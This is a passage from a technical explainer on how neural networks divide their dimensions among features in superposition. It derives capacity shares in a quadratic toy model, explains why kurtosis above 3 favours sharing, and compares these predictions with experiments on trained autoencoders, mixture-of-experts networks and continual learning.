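Suppose there are four features with importances 3, 1, 1 and 0.1, two dimensions, and a kurtosis of 9. The formula for the shares becomes

C_i = (8v_i/λ − 2) / 6.

We first guess that all four features get a share. Their importances add up to 5.1, so λ = 8 × 5.1/(6 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2.04. The formula gives shares of about 1.63, 0.32, 0.32 and −0.27. Replacing the first with 1 and the last with 0 gives a total of 1.64, which is less than 2, so λ is too high. Feature 1 therefore gets a full dimension, but feature 4 might still get a share at a lower λ.

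Next, we set feature 1 aside and let the other three features share the second dimension. This gives λ = 8 × 2.1/(6 × 1 + 2 × 3) = 1.4 and shares of 0.62, 0.62 and −0.24. Setting the negative share to 0 raises the total to 1.24, more than the one dimension available. Now λ is too low, so feature 4 must get nothing.

That leaves features 2 and 3, and

λ = 8 × 2/(6 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 1.6.

Features 2 and 3 each get a share of (8/1.6 − 2)/6 = 0.5. Feature 1 is above the threshold of 1.6 for a full dimension, feature 4 is below the threshold of 2 × 1.6/8 = 0.4 for a share, and the other two are in between, so the groups are right.

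| Feature | Importance v_i | Capacity C_i | Squared length n_i | Marginal value | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.12 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.12 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The marginal values satisfy the conditions. The two features that share have the same marginal value, 2λ² = 5.12. Feature 1 has a higher value, but it already has a full dimension and can't receive more. Feature 4 has a lower value even at zero capacity, so moving capacity to it from any other feature would raise the loss.

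The total loss is 3.28. We can check this by writing down a weight matrix. One choice is w_1 = (1.73, 0), w_2 = w_3 = (0, 0.89) and w_4 = (0, 0), for which the network's output is

3x_1² + 0.8(x_2 + x_3)² + 0.5.

The target is 3x_1² + x_2² + x_3² + 0.1x_4². The output's coefficients on the squares are wrong by 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which adds 8 × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.72 to the loss. The output also contains the product 1.6x_2x_3, which is not in the target and adds 1.6² = 2.56, for a total of 3.28.

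If feature 2 gets the whole second dimension, the network represents features 1 and 2 exactly and ignores features 3 and 4, which adds 8 and 0.08 to the loss, for a total of 8.08. This is wasteful because moving a little capacity from feature 2 to feature 3 would raise feature 2's loss at a rate of only 2 per dimension, while lowering feature 3's at a rate of 32.

### Changing the number of dimensions or competitors

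With only one dimension, the most important feature doesn't get all of it, because it is three times as important as the next feature and preventing sharing takes a factor of 4. The solution is λ = 3.33, with shares of about 0.87, 0.07, 0.07 and 0, and a loss of 15.19. Giving the whole dimension to feature 1 would raise the loss to 16.08.

With two dimensions, feature 1 gets a full one and features 2 and 3 get half each. With three, features 1, 2 and 3 each get a full dimension, and feature 4 still gets nothing because feature 3 is ten times as important as feature 4. The loss is then only 0.08.

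Other features affect how much capacity a feature gets only through λ. Suppose we return to two dimensions and add more features with importance 1. If m of them share the second dimension, λ = 8m/(6 + 2m), which is 1.6 for two features, 2 for three and 3 for nine. With a tenth, λ would exceed 3, the importance of feature 1, so feature 1 would have to give up some of its dimension even though each of the others is only a third as important.

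λ stays below 4 however many competitors we add, because at λ = 4 features with importance 1 would get no capacity. A feature with importance 4 or more would therefore always keep its full dimension in this setting.

### Building the weight matrix

The squared lengths n_i = λC_i match those required in a single block of an efficient embedding, so some weight matrix achieves this solution.

To build it, we start with a matrix whose rows are orthogonal and have length 1, and whose columns have squared lengths C_i. We then multiply each sharing feature's column by √λ and each full feature's column by √v_i. Neither scaling changes any feature's capacity.

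Features can sometimes be split into smaller blocks without changing the loss. For example, six features with half a dimension each can form either a single block or three opposite pairs with the same λ. The formula for the shares therefore doesn't determine how many features each neuron responds to.

### One feature among equals

To see how importance and kurtosis affect a feature's share, Scherlis and colleagues consider one feature with importance V and N − 1 others with importance 1. If all N features share, the formula for λ gives

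λ = (k − 1)(N − 1 + V) / ((k − 3)D + 2N),

and the share of the first feature is

C_1 = ((k − 3)D + 2N)V / ((k − 3)(N − 1 + V)) − 2/(k − 3).

At V = 1, this simplifies to D/N, as it should when all features are identical. Equal shares are not a general rule. *Emergent phases of superposition* finds that ReLU autoencoders can represent some equally important features and ignore others.

The share reaches 0 at a low value of V and 1 at a high value. We can find both boundaries from the features with importance 1. When the first feature gets nothing, the other N − 1 share all D dimensions, so

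λ = (k − 1)(N − 1) / ((k − 3)D + 2(N − 1)).

The first feature gets nothing as long as V is at most 2λ/(k − 1), which means

V ≤ 2(N − 1) / ((k − 3)D + 2(N − 1)).

When the first feature is full, the others share D − 1 dimensions. We replace D with D − 1 in the formula for λ, and the condition V ≥ λ becomes

V ≥ (k − 1)(N − 1) / ((k − 3)(D − 1) + 2(N − 1)).

For six features in three dimensions with k = 9, the first feature gets nothing when V is below 10/28 ≈ 0.36 and a full dimension when V is above 40/22 ≈ 1.82. Between these boundaries, its share is C_1 = 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3, which is about 0.12 at V = 0.5, exactly 1/2 at V = 1, and about 0.82 at V = 1.5. Over the same range, the share of each of the other five features falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

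Adding dimensions lowers both boundaries. With five dimensions instead of three, the first feature gets nothing when V is below 0.25 and a full dimension when V is above about 1.18. At V = 1, each of the six features gets 5/6 of a dimension.

### The map of importance and sparsity

We can draw these boundaries on a map, with V increasing from left to right and the activation probability p from bottom to top, so dense features are at the top and sparse ones at the bottom. If a feature is uniform on an interval centred on zero when active, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so each height on the map corresponds to one value of k. This table lists the boundaries for six features in three dimensions.

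| Activation probability p | Kurtosis k | Nothing if V is at most | Full dimension if V is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

In the upper part of the map, where p is above 0.6, a vertical line at V = 1 separates two regions. The first feature gets nothing to the left of the line, where it is less important than the others, and a full dimension to the right, where it is more important. At p = 0.6 the line splits into two boundaries, which move apart as p falls. Between them, the first feature gets a share of a dimension, and its capacity rises continuously from 0 to 1 from left to right, without the jump that occurs at higher p.

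As features become sparser, the region widens in both directions. Its lower boundary approaches zero, so even a very unimportant feature eventually gets a share, because the first bit of capacity is worth (k − 1)²V²/2, which grows without limit as k grows. The upper boundary rises only toward (N − 1)/(D − 1), which is 2.5 here, so a feature more than 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension however sparse the features are.

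This limit arises because a feature's share is close to v_i/λ when k is very large, so features receive capacity in proportion to their importance. The first feature's proportional share of three dimensions is 3V/(5 + V), which reaches a full dimension at V = 2.5.

Scherlis and colleagues compare the map to the phase diagram of a physical system in which a line of abrupt changes ends at a critical point. Beyond that point, the change from one state to the other is gradual. On the map, the critical point is at V = 1 and k = 3, where the vertical line splits.

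The comparison works better if we track the first feature's marginal value of capacity rather than its capacity. When k is below 3, the marginal value jumps from (k − 1)²/2 to 2 as V passes 1. The jump shrinks as k approaches 3 and disappears at the critical point. For larger k, the marginal value is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly at the edges of the sharing region. Scherlis and colleagues point out that typical physical transitions of this kind don't have these abrupt changes in slope, and they do not know whether the behaviour that physicists study near critical points has a counterpart here.

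## Why does kurtosis decide whether features share dimensions?

Dropping a feature leaves its square, x_i², with the wrong coefficient in the output. Sharing a dimension makes the coefficient more accurate but adds unwanted products such as x_i x_j. The kurtosis k determines how much a wrong coefficient adds to the loss compared with an unwanted product. The two add equally to the loss at k = 3, and sharing is worthwhile only when k is greater than 3.

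### Separating out the excess kurtosis

The expected loss of the quadratic model is

L = (k − 1)Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

The first sum covers the diagonal entries of the matrix WᵀW − diag(v), where diag(v) has the importances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the second covers its other entries. Let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squares of all the entries of a matrix A. Splitting k − 1 into 2 and k − 3 then gives

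L = 2‖WᵀW − diag(v)‖² + (k − 3)Σ_i (n_i − v_i)².

This form of the loss follows from Scherlis and colleagues' formula by this one step of algebra, though they don't write it this way. The version by Gamarnik and colleagues already has this form once the best bias removes its first term. Statisticians call k − 3 the excess kurtosis.

At k = 3 only the first term is left, and the problem is to make WᵀW, which has rank at most D, as close as possible to diag(v). According to the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-D approximation of a matrix keeps its D largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. The singular values of diag(v) are the importances, so the best WᵀW has the D largest v_i on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The D most important features get orthogonal embedding vectors with squared lengths v_i, and the others get zero vectors. This solution is unique unless the D-th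 and (D+1)-th largest importances are equal.

The same theorem covers lower kurtosis if we split the loss differently:

L = (k − 1)‖WᵀW − diag(v)‖² + (3 − k)Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

For k between 1 and 3, neither coefficient is negative. Keeping the D most important features on orthogonal vectors minimises the first term and makes the second zero, so no W gives a lower loss. This proves the all-or-nothing result without using capacities.

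When the kurtosis k is above 3 and there are more features than dimensions, no W minimises both terms of the excess-kurtosis form. The coefficient errors are all zero only if each feature i has a vector of squared length v_i, and then some vectors must overlap. As k rises, coefficient errors get more weight in the loss, so more overlap is worth accepting to reduce them.

Two features of importance 1 and a single neuron are enough to see the trade-off. If the neuron stores only x_1, the matrix WᵀW − diag(v) is

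[0, 0; 0, −1].

If both features have the embedding vector 0.71, it is

[−0.5, 0.5; 0.5, −0.5].

The squared entries add up to 1 in both cases. The diagonal contributes all of this total when the network drops a feature, but only half when the features share. The loss is therefore 2 + (k − 3) for dropping and 2 + (k − 3)/2 for sharing, and the two are equal at k = 3.

### Why the Gaussian is the boundary

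A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. When the inputs are independent Gaussians with equal variances, their joint distribution is the same in every rotated basis, so nothing in the data distinguishes the axes that define the individual features. No other independent inputs have this symmetry, as John Herschel argued in 1850 and James Clerk Maxwell in 1860.

To see what this means for sharing, we can rotate the two-feature example by 45°. Let

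s = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and d = (x_1 − x_2)/√2.

The target x_1² + x_2² equals s² + d², so the neuron can represent x_1² and drop x_2², or represent s² and drop d². The bias makes up for the mean of the dropped square, so the loss is that square's variance.

The variance of x_2² is k − 1. The kurtosis of d is (k + 3)/2, halfway between k and 3, so the variance of d² is (k + 1)/2. For Gaussian features, d and x_2 have the same distribution, so it makes no difference which square the network drops.

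Mixing independent features always brings the kurtosis closer to 3, the Gaussian value. If k is above 3, mixing makes extreme values rarer, so d² varies less than x_2² and dropping it increases the loss less. If k is below 3, mixing makes extreme values more common, so dropping d² increases the loss more than dropping x_2² would.

The boundary is k = 3 even if the features aren't Gaussian. The expected loss involves no moments above the fourth, so independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis 3 all give the same loss for a given W. One such feature equals √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise zero, which is far from a Gaussian distribution.

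If all the importances are also equal, the target has no preferred axes either, because Σ_i x_i² is the squared length of x and doesn't change under rotation. With importances of 1, any W with WWᵀ = I reaches the lowest loss, 2(N − D). Such matrices can divide all D dimensions among the features in every possible way, so a feature can get a full dimension, part of one or none without changing the loss. Shi and colleagues use the same low-rank argument for reconstruction, where the best linear readout of N uncorrelated features with variance 1 has a total squared error of N − D.

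A small change in kurtosis breaks this tie. For the same matrices, n_i equals C_i, so the loss is

L = 2(N − D) + (k − 3)Σ_i (1 − C_i)².

The sum is smallest when all the shares are equal and largest when every share is 0 or 1. For six features in three dimensions, it is 1.5 with equal shares and 3 with all-or-nothing shares. Equal shares are therefore better whenever k is above 3, and all-or-nothing shares whenever it is below 3.

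### The four features at lower kurtosis

The example with importances 3, 1, 1 and 0.1 in two dimensions had k = 9, and features 2 and 3 split the second dimension. We can now repeat it for other values of k. If these two features share equally, their best squared length is (k − 1)/(k + 1), and together they contribute

4(k − 1)/(k + 1)

to the loss. If one of them gets the whole dimension, the other contributes k − 1.

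At k = 2, the loss is 1.33 if features 2 and 3 share the second dimension and 1 if one of them is dropped. The best division therefore gives the whole dimension to one of them, and either choice is equally good.

At k = 3, both options give a loss of 2. So does every other split, such as 0.7 and 0.3, because each feature's reduced loss is now the straight line 2(1 − C_i). At both values of k, feature 1 keeps its own dimension and feature 4 gets no capacity.

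As k grows, the cost of dropping one of the two features increases without limit, while the cost of sharing never exceeds 4.

### From sparsity to kurtosis

Sparse features tend to have high kurtosis. In an appendix, Scherlis and colleagues consider a feature x that takes the value of a random variable z with probability p and is otherwise zero. If z has mean 0, switching it off some of the time multiplies both its second and its fourth moment by p. The kurtosis of x is the fourth moment divided by the square of the second, so

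kurtosis of x = pE[z⁴] / (pE[z²])² = (kurtosis of z)/p.

The kurtosis of x is above 3 when p is less than a third of the kurtosis of z. This table compares four choices of z, all with mean 0. A random sign is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a Laplace variable's density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero.

| Distribution when active | Kurtosis if always active | Sharing possible when | Kurtosis at p = 0.5 | Kurtosis at p = 0.1 |
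|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign | 1 | p < 1/3 | 2 | 10 |
| Uniform | 1.8 | p < 0.6 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Gaussian | 3 | p < 1 | 6 | 30 |
| Laplace | 6 | any p | 12 | 60 |

The random-sign feature is the clearest example of why sparsity favours sharing. To keep the variance at 1, the feature must equal 1/√p or −1/√p when active. Its square is 1/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so the mean square of x_2² is 1/p. The product x_1x_2 also has size 1/p when it isn't zero, but both features must be active, which has probability p². Its mean square is therefore 1 whatever the value of p. With p = 0.1, omitting x_2² gives a mean squared error of 10, or 9 once the bias has corrected the average. An unwanted x_1x_2 term with an equally large coefficient gives an error of 1.

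Dividing by p is valid only when z has mean 0. The ReLU autoencoder's inputs lie between 0 and 1 when active, so they don't meet this condition. If we shift and rescale such a feature to mean 0 and variance 1, its kurtosis is above 3 only when p is below about 0.41, rather than 0.6.

### Kurtosis without sparsity

A feature can have high kurtosis without ever being exactly zero, if most of its values are small and a few are large. For example, a Laplace feature that is always active has a kurtosis of 6. A uniform feature that is active only 30% of the time also has a kurtosis of 6, so the best division in the quadratic model is the same for both.

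A feature can have high kurtosis because it is almost always on. Suppose a feature takes the higher of two values 90% of the time. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, the values are 1/3 and −3, and the kurtosis is about 8.1. A feature that takes the higher value only 10% of the time has the same kurtosis, because its rare value is equally far from the mean.

Conversely, features that are zero half of the time don't necessarily share dimensions. A random sign with p = 0.5 has k = 2, so each feature still gets a full dimension or none. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the result as one role of sparsity rather than a universal criterion, and warn against applying the threshold to another model without checking its moments, centring and objective.

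### Very high kurtosis

When k is very large, the best shares approach v_i/λ, with a maximum of 1. In the excess-kurtosis form of the loss, the coefficient of Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² becomes so large that each squared length n_i must approach the feature's importance v_i. The network can then reduce the loss only by arranging vectors of these fixed lengths to interfere as little as possible. For the features that share dimensions, the best arrangement is a tight frame, where capacity is proportional to squared length and therefore to importance.

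In the four-feature example, feature 4 gets nothing until k exceeds 39. Uniform features pass that threshold only if they are active less than about 4.6% of the time. As k grows, λ approaches 2.1, the shares approach 1, 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048, and the loss approaches 4.8. Giving the second dimension to feature 2 alone would produce a loss of 1.01(k − 1), which grows without limit as k increases.

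### A jump or a smooth change

The jump in capacity below k = 3 and the continuous change above it also occur with only two features and one dimension. If their importances are 1 and V, the features share the dimension when k is above 3 and V is between 2/(k − 1) and (k − 1)/2. This range widens as k increases, from 0.91 to 1.1 at k = 3.2 and from 0.25 to 4 at k = 9.

Scherlis and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the marginal-value curves, but they confusingly call the curves for dense features both convex and concave in the same paragraph. The curves are convex on both sides of k = 3, but marginal value rises with capacity when k < 3 and falls with capacity when k > 3.

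Physicists distinguish abrupt and continuous changes in a similar way. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) gives the example of water and vapour, whose density changes abruptly at the transition even though the forces between molecules vary smoothly. *Zero-freeness for Random Regular Graphs up to the Replica Symmetry Breaking Threshold* (2026) defines a phase transition more formally, as a point where the free energy of a very large system stops being an analytic function of its parameters. Paul Ehrenfest classified transitions by the lowest-order derivative of the free energy that behaves irregularly there.

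We can apply Ehrenfest's classification to the quadratic model by using the lowest achievable loss in place of the free energy. With two features and k below 3, this loss is (k − 1)V² for V below 1 and k − 1 for V above 1. Its slope drops suddenly from 2(k − 1) to 0 at V = 1, so the transition is first-order. When k is above 3, the slope is continuous, but its rate of change jumps where sharing begins and where it ends, so both transitions are second-order.

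This fits Scherlis and colleagues' comparison with a physical critical point, where the difference in density between liquid water and its vapour shrinks to zero. The jump in capacity is always from 0 to 1, so marginal value is a better "order parameter", the quantity that distinguishes the phases. Its jump falls from 1.5 at k = 2 to about 0.2 at k = 2.9.

Their reservations concern the abrupt changes in slope at the edges of the sharing region and also critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near a critical point. The jump in marginal value shrinks roughly as 2(3 − k) near k = 3, so its exponent is 1. But physicists care about critical exponents largely because very different systems share them, and a calculation in a single toy model can't show that other systems share this one.

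Another difference is that the quadratic model has a true singularity with just two features, whereas a physical system has one only in the limit of infinitely many particles. The model's singularity comes from choosing the exact minimum of the loss while keeping each capacity between 0 and 1.

Other work on superposition uses the term "phase change" differently. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses it for any discrete boundary between regions of sparsity and relative importance. *Emergent phases of superposition* is closer to the meaning in physics. Its order parameter is the fraction of features that a ReLU autoencoder represents, which rises continuously with the number of dimensions and reaches 1 at a critical width. The experiments use 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on average. The transition becomes sharp only in the limit of large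 numbers of features, dimensions and active features.

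## Do trained networks divide their dimensions this way?

Small networks trained on the quadratic model's task divide their dimensions at least roughly as the model predicts. ReLU autoencoders match the prediction only partly. Their sparse features share dimensions, but they tend to form pairs in which each feature gets half a dimension, whereas the quadratic model predicts that the shares change gradually.

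Later studies mostly use C_i as a measurement. We can compute C_i for any weight matrix, so measuring it tests the capacity account only if we compare the result with a predicted division. Scherlis and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2022.

### Predicted and trained shares

They trained networks with three neurons on six features, five of which were equally important. They varied the importance V of the sixth feature and the sparsity of all six, and recorded the sixth feature's capacity for each combination. They then plotted the results as a map beside the one the formula gives.

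The two maps have the same general shape. When features are dense, capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as V passes 1, and when they are sparse, it rises steadily. This match wasn't guaranteed, because training adjusts the weights step by step and could have stopped at a worse division. Scherlis and colleagues compared the maps by eye and didn't report how far the trained capacities were from the predicted ones, so the comparison supports the shape of the solution better than its exact boundaries.

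They also tried two activation functions that the formula doesn't cover, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth function close to ReLU). They changed the target to match the network, so a ReLU network had to compute a weighted sum of ReLUs instead of squares. The maps kept the same general shape for all three activation functions, with both three and five neurons.

Increasing returns to capacity would explain the sharp switch for dense features, and diminishing returns would explain the gradual sharing for sparse ones. But Scherlis and colleagues calculated marginal values only for squared activations, so this explanation is inferred from the shape of the maps for ReLU and GeLU.

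The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues matches the quadratic model less closely. In both, very unimportant features get no capacity, and sharing depends on sparsity. But over a large part of the autoencoder's map, the varied feature's capacity stays close to 1/2 instead of changing with importance. Features also share dimensions over a wider range of importances. With six features in three dimensions, a feature can stay in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than any other. This is an exception to the claim in Scherlis and colleagues' introduction that both models always give a full dimension to a feature that is much more important than the rest.

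### Why the autoencoder stays near one half

Scherlis and colleagues attribute the region near 1/2 to opposite pairs, which are blocks of two features in one dimension. They inferred this from the capacities, and the autoencoder's loss makes it plausible.

When feature i is the only active one, its reading is n_i x_i, where n_i is the squared length of its vector. This reading is correct if n_i is 1, whatever the feature's importance. Importance affects the best lengths only through inputs in which both features of a pair are active, which are rare when features are sparse. Both vectors in a pair therefore have lengths close to 1, and two opposite vectors of equal length have half a dimension each. To show the region clearly, Scherlis and colleagues drew contours at capacities of 0.47 and 0.53. The squared lengths of a pair with these capacities differ by only about 13%.

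The quadratic model also gives each feature a share of 1/2 when six equally important features divide three dimensions, but a slight change in a feature's importance changes its best length and its share.

A short calculation suggests why even a very important feature stays in a pair. Six features fit exactly into three dimensions as three opposite pairs. Suppose active features take random values between 0 and 1, as in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, and one pair has importances I and 1. The pair makes an error only when both features are active, which has probability p². Each reading is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6. The pair therefore adds

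p²(I + 1)/6

to the loss.

Giving the important feature its own dimension would leave two dimensions for the other five features. At most four arrows in a plane can avoid acute angles with one another, so the network would have to drop a feature or accept positive interference, which a ReLU doesn't remove. Dropping a feature of importance 1 adds about p/3 to the loss. With one feature dropped, the dedicated dimension lowers the total loss only if I is above about 2/p, or 200 when p is 0.01. Arranging the five features in a pentagon adds less loss than dropping one, which lowers the threshold. But a pentagon causes errors even when only one feature is active, so the loss it adds is also proportional to p, and the threshold still grows as features become sparser.

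With six features in five dimensions, the important feature can leave its pair without that drawback. The other five fit into the remaining four dimensions as one pair and three single features. The important feature should therefore get its own dimension as soon as it matters more than the others. This fits the maps, in which extremely important features no longer share a dimension when there is only one more feature than there are dimensions.

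The two models scale importance differently, but this can't explain the gap. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in the quadratic model always has its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as the others. Because that model squares importance, this corresponds to a factor of 6.25 in the autoencoder's loss, still far below "orders of magnitude".

Under the general conditions for the best division, a feature's share can stay near 1/2 over a range of importances if capacity just below 1/2 is worth much more than capacity just above it. But predicting such a region would require the autoencoder's loss as a function of capacity, which Scherlis and colleagues did not derive.

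### Does training use the whole budget?

If extra capacity never raises the loss, the best division uses all D dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues checked this with 3,200 ReLU autoencoders, each trained on 1,024 features of equal importance and sparsity. They trained two networks for each combination of 32 widths, from 16 to 512 dimensions, and 50 levels of sparsity, from features that are always active to features that are zero 99% of the time. The capacities added up to approximately D in every network.

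This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random weights also come close to the budget when features greatly outnumber dimensions. The table applies the earlier estimate for random unit vectors to 1,024 features.

| Dimensions | Total capacity of random vectors | Fraction of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.8 | 99% |
| 128 | 114 | 89% |
| 256 | 205 | 80% |
| 512 | 342 | 67% |

The narrowest networks would have used nearly all their capacity without training. The result is more informative for the widest networks, where random vectors would leave a third of the capacity unused.

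At high sparsity, the totals fall slightly below D. Ivanov and colleagues don't quantify this shortfall in their text, but they identify its source. The weight matrices still have full rank, so no dimension is empty. The shortfall is the sum of the gaps between the features' capacities and their leverage scores.

They also prove a limit on each gap. If the crowding of the directions that a feature uses ranges from a to b, its capacity is below its leverage score by at most a fraction

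((b − a)/(b + a))².

For the two vectors at 60°, the limit is 25% and the actual gap is 20%. If the crowding ranges only from 0.9 to 1.1, the gap can't exceed 1%. Small differences in crowding therefore barely reduce the total.

A few features can still have large gaps. By another of their bounds, if the total is 98% of the budget, features with a gap of at least 20% can account for up to a tenth of the total leverage. Ivanov and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the sparsest networks, where a minority of features spread over directions that were crowded to quite different degrees.

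The total also doesn't show how a network divides its dimensions. It equals D whether all 1,024 features have equal shares or the network gives D features a full dimension each and ignores the rest. Every feature in these runs had the same importance and sparsity, so there was no unequal division to compare with a prediction. In another experiment, Ivanov and colleagues gave features different sparsities and again found that capacity was proportional to squared length within groups of features, as it is in efficient embeddings. They did not check whether each feature's share was the best one for its sparsity.

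Ivanov and colleagues' analysis of training partly explains why networks stay near the budget. Under uniform sparsity, if the embedding vectors form sufficiently symmetric tight frames, training with very small steps no longer moves features between eigenspaces of the frame operator. They suggest that networks remain in these arrangements, but they do not prove that training has to reach them.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* extends the check to mixture-of-experts networks, which contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only some of them. In the paper's toy autoencoders, the features are again the input coordinates, and each of the E experts embeds them in its own m-dimensional layer. The feature capacities across all the experts add up to about E × m, although the paper gives no table of totals.

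A full budget means something slightly different here, because a feature can have a full dimension in each of several experts, and its capacities can then add up to more than 1. Two experts that each represent the same m features perfectly use a budget of 2m but represent only m distinct features.

### Eight neurons with a total below two

One study seems to contradict the expectation that networks use the whole budget. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained small ReLU networks to decide whether an input satisfies a logical formula such as

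(x_1 and x_2 and x_3 and x_4) or (x_5 and x_6 and x_7 and x_8).

Each group of four variables is a clause, and every variable appears exactly once. Some of the networks had eight hidden neurons, and therefore a capacity budget of 8. Their total capacity was only about 1.9 with 12 variables, but 7.7 with 128.

The total is low mostly because of what counts as a feature. Kong and colleagues call the clauses features, but they apply the capacity formula to the columns of the first weight matrix, which has one column per variable. All four variables in a clause have the same role, because the network only needs to know whether all of them are true. In the solution that Kong and colleagues describe, a neuron uses four positive weights and a negative bias to detect a clause, so it fires only when all four variables are true. This tends to make the four columns point in the same direction.

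Four identical columns that don't overlap with any others have a capacity of 1/4 each, or 1 in total. Twelve variables make three clauses, so a network that treats the variables in each clause identically can't have a total capacity above 3, no matter how many neurons it has. Counting each clause as a single feature gives the same limit, because three features can't use more than three dimensions.

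Twelve random vectors in eight dimensions have a total capacity of about 5, so the total of 1.9 suggests that training aligned the columns rather than just failing to spread them out. The prediction that the full budget will be used assumes that extra capacity is always useful. That assumption doesn't hold for individual variables in this task, because a network gains little from distinguishing variables it only needs together.

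Eight neurons are enough to give three clauses orthogonal directions, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the gap between 1.9 and 3. One possible explanation is that removing the remaining overlap between clauses improves the loss very little once the classifier's output reliably falls on the right side of the threshold. Training may also stop before it has removed all the overlap that matters.

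The network with 128 variables uses nearly its whole capacity budget, but this isn't evidence of a good division either, because 128 random vectors in eight dimensions already have a total capacity of about 7.6.

### Adding neurons without adding weights

Kong and colleagues measured these totals to find out what happens when a network has more neurons but no more nonzero weights. They usually trained a network for 25 passes through the data, split each neuron into two or four, and trained it for another 25. Each new neuron received a separate share of the original neuron's inputs. Splitting duplicates the weights that leave each neuron, so Kong and colleagues removed the smallest weights to compensate. For comparison, they trained the original network for the same total time.

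In an example with eight clauses and eight neurons, the original network reached a test accuracy of 78.7%. Doubling the number of neurons and dividing the inputs randomly raised accuracy to 88.7%. When Kong and colleagues instead kept the variables of each clause together, accuracy was 99.4%.

Total capacity rose too, from 1.9 to 2.7 with 12 variables and from 7.7 to 16.9 with 128. Because 16.9 is above 16, it can only come from splitting each neuron into four, for a total of 32 neurons. The network's available capacity therefore rose from 8 to 32, and the fraction it used fell from 96% to 53%.

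Part of the rise in capacity comes directly from splitting neurons. Suppose one neuron receives two variables from different clauses, each with a weight of 1. Their weight columns are identical, so each variable has half a dimension. If we split the neuron in two and send one variable to each new neuron, both variables have a full dimension before any further training. A higher total after splitting therefore doesn't show that training found a better division.

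The accuracy results are better evidence that interference from overlapping features can reduce accuracy. Accuracy and capacity rose together as Kong and colleagues varied the width, and splitting generally helped most when the original network had few neurons for its number of clauses. They also tested networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights as the split networks, but let the new neurons receive overlapping sets of inputs. These networks generally performed worse, so the number of neurons alone doesn't explain the improvement. These experiments don't test whether a network gives each feature the share of capacity that minimises the network's loss, because Kong and colleagues did not calculate the best shares for this task.

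### When the total is not enough

The mixture-of-experts experiments show why total capacity can be a poor way to compare architectures. One experiment used 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions, either in a single network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. If the embeddings are efficient, total capacity is about 20 in every case.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* therefore compares the number of features per dimension. It estimates this by dividing the sum of the squared lengths n_i by the number of dimensions, then averaging over experts, weighted by how often the router uses each one. For a single layer, the estimate is the average crowding of its directions. It equals 1 if every represented feature has a vector of length 1 and its own dimension, and 2 if the layer consists of opposite pairs.

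The single network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts increased. This reduction in superposition made the features easier to separate. The single network still had the lowest reconstruction error at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

In smaller experiments with two or three features, the single networks switched sharply between ignoring a feature, making it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own. With several experts, the changes were more gradual. We can't compare these results directly with the formula for the quadratic model, because the loss is different and the router changes which inputs each expert receives. A feature's sparsity within an expert can therefore differ from its sparsity in the data.

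### Capacity lost through forgetting

A network that learns one task after another often loses its ability to do the earlier ones. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses capacity to study what happens to individual features when this occurs. A feature can lose capacity because its vector turns towards other features' vectors or because it gets shorter while overlapping with them. A later layer can also fail to read a feature whose capacity hasn't changed, if the feature's vector moves and the layer doesn't adjust.

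Masip and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 before computing capacity, to separate the effect of overlap from that of length. For example, if two features have the embedding vectors 2 and 1 on the same line, their capacities are 4/5 and 1/5. After scaling, each has a capacity of 1/2. If the second vector shrinks from 1 to 0.5, its capacity falls to 1/17, but its capacity after scaling is still 1/2.

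The first experiment trained a toy network on five tasks in a row. The features were known inputs, as in the other toy models. Forgetting was worst when all features remained active in every task but each task depended on only some of them. In that case, the vectors of features from earlier tasks became shorter and overlapped more. Features lost much less capacity when the tasks used entirely different features. Adding layers made capacity loss worse in both settings.

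Masip and colleagues then measured capacity in a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on images from ten classes, with two classes in each successive task. The network's features were not known in advance, so they estimated them with a crosscoder, a tool that learns a shared list of features for several versions of a network and a vector for each feature in each version. They treated these vectors as embedding vectors and followed the five most important features of each task.

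Accuracy on earlier tasks fell, but the scaled capacities in the penultimate layer stayed largely stable. The vectors became shorter. Masip and colleagues also built a new output layer that followed the features' changed directions, which restored accuracy on the first task but helped only slightly on the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting in this experiment. In two earlier layers, the features gained capacity as training continued. They found more overlap when they used a single output layer for all ten classes instead of one for each task.

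These results are preliminary, as Masip and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated the experiment with only four random starting points, and a crosscoder gives only an approximate list of features. They also overinterpret capacity when they claim that a perfect linear readout is possible only when a feature has a capacity of 1, and that later layers can't recover lost capacity. The earlier example of two vectors 45° apart contradicts both claims, because a linear decoder recovers both features exactly.

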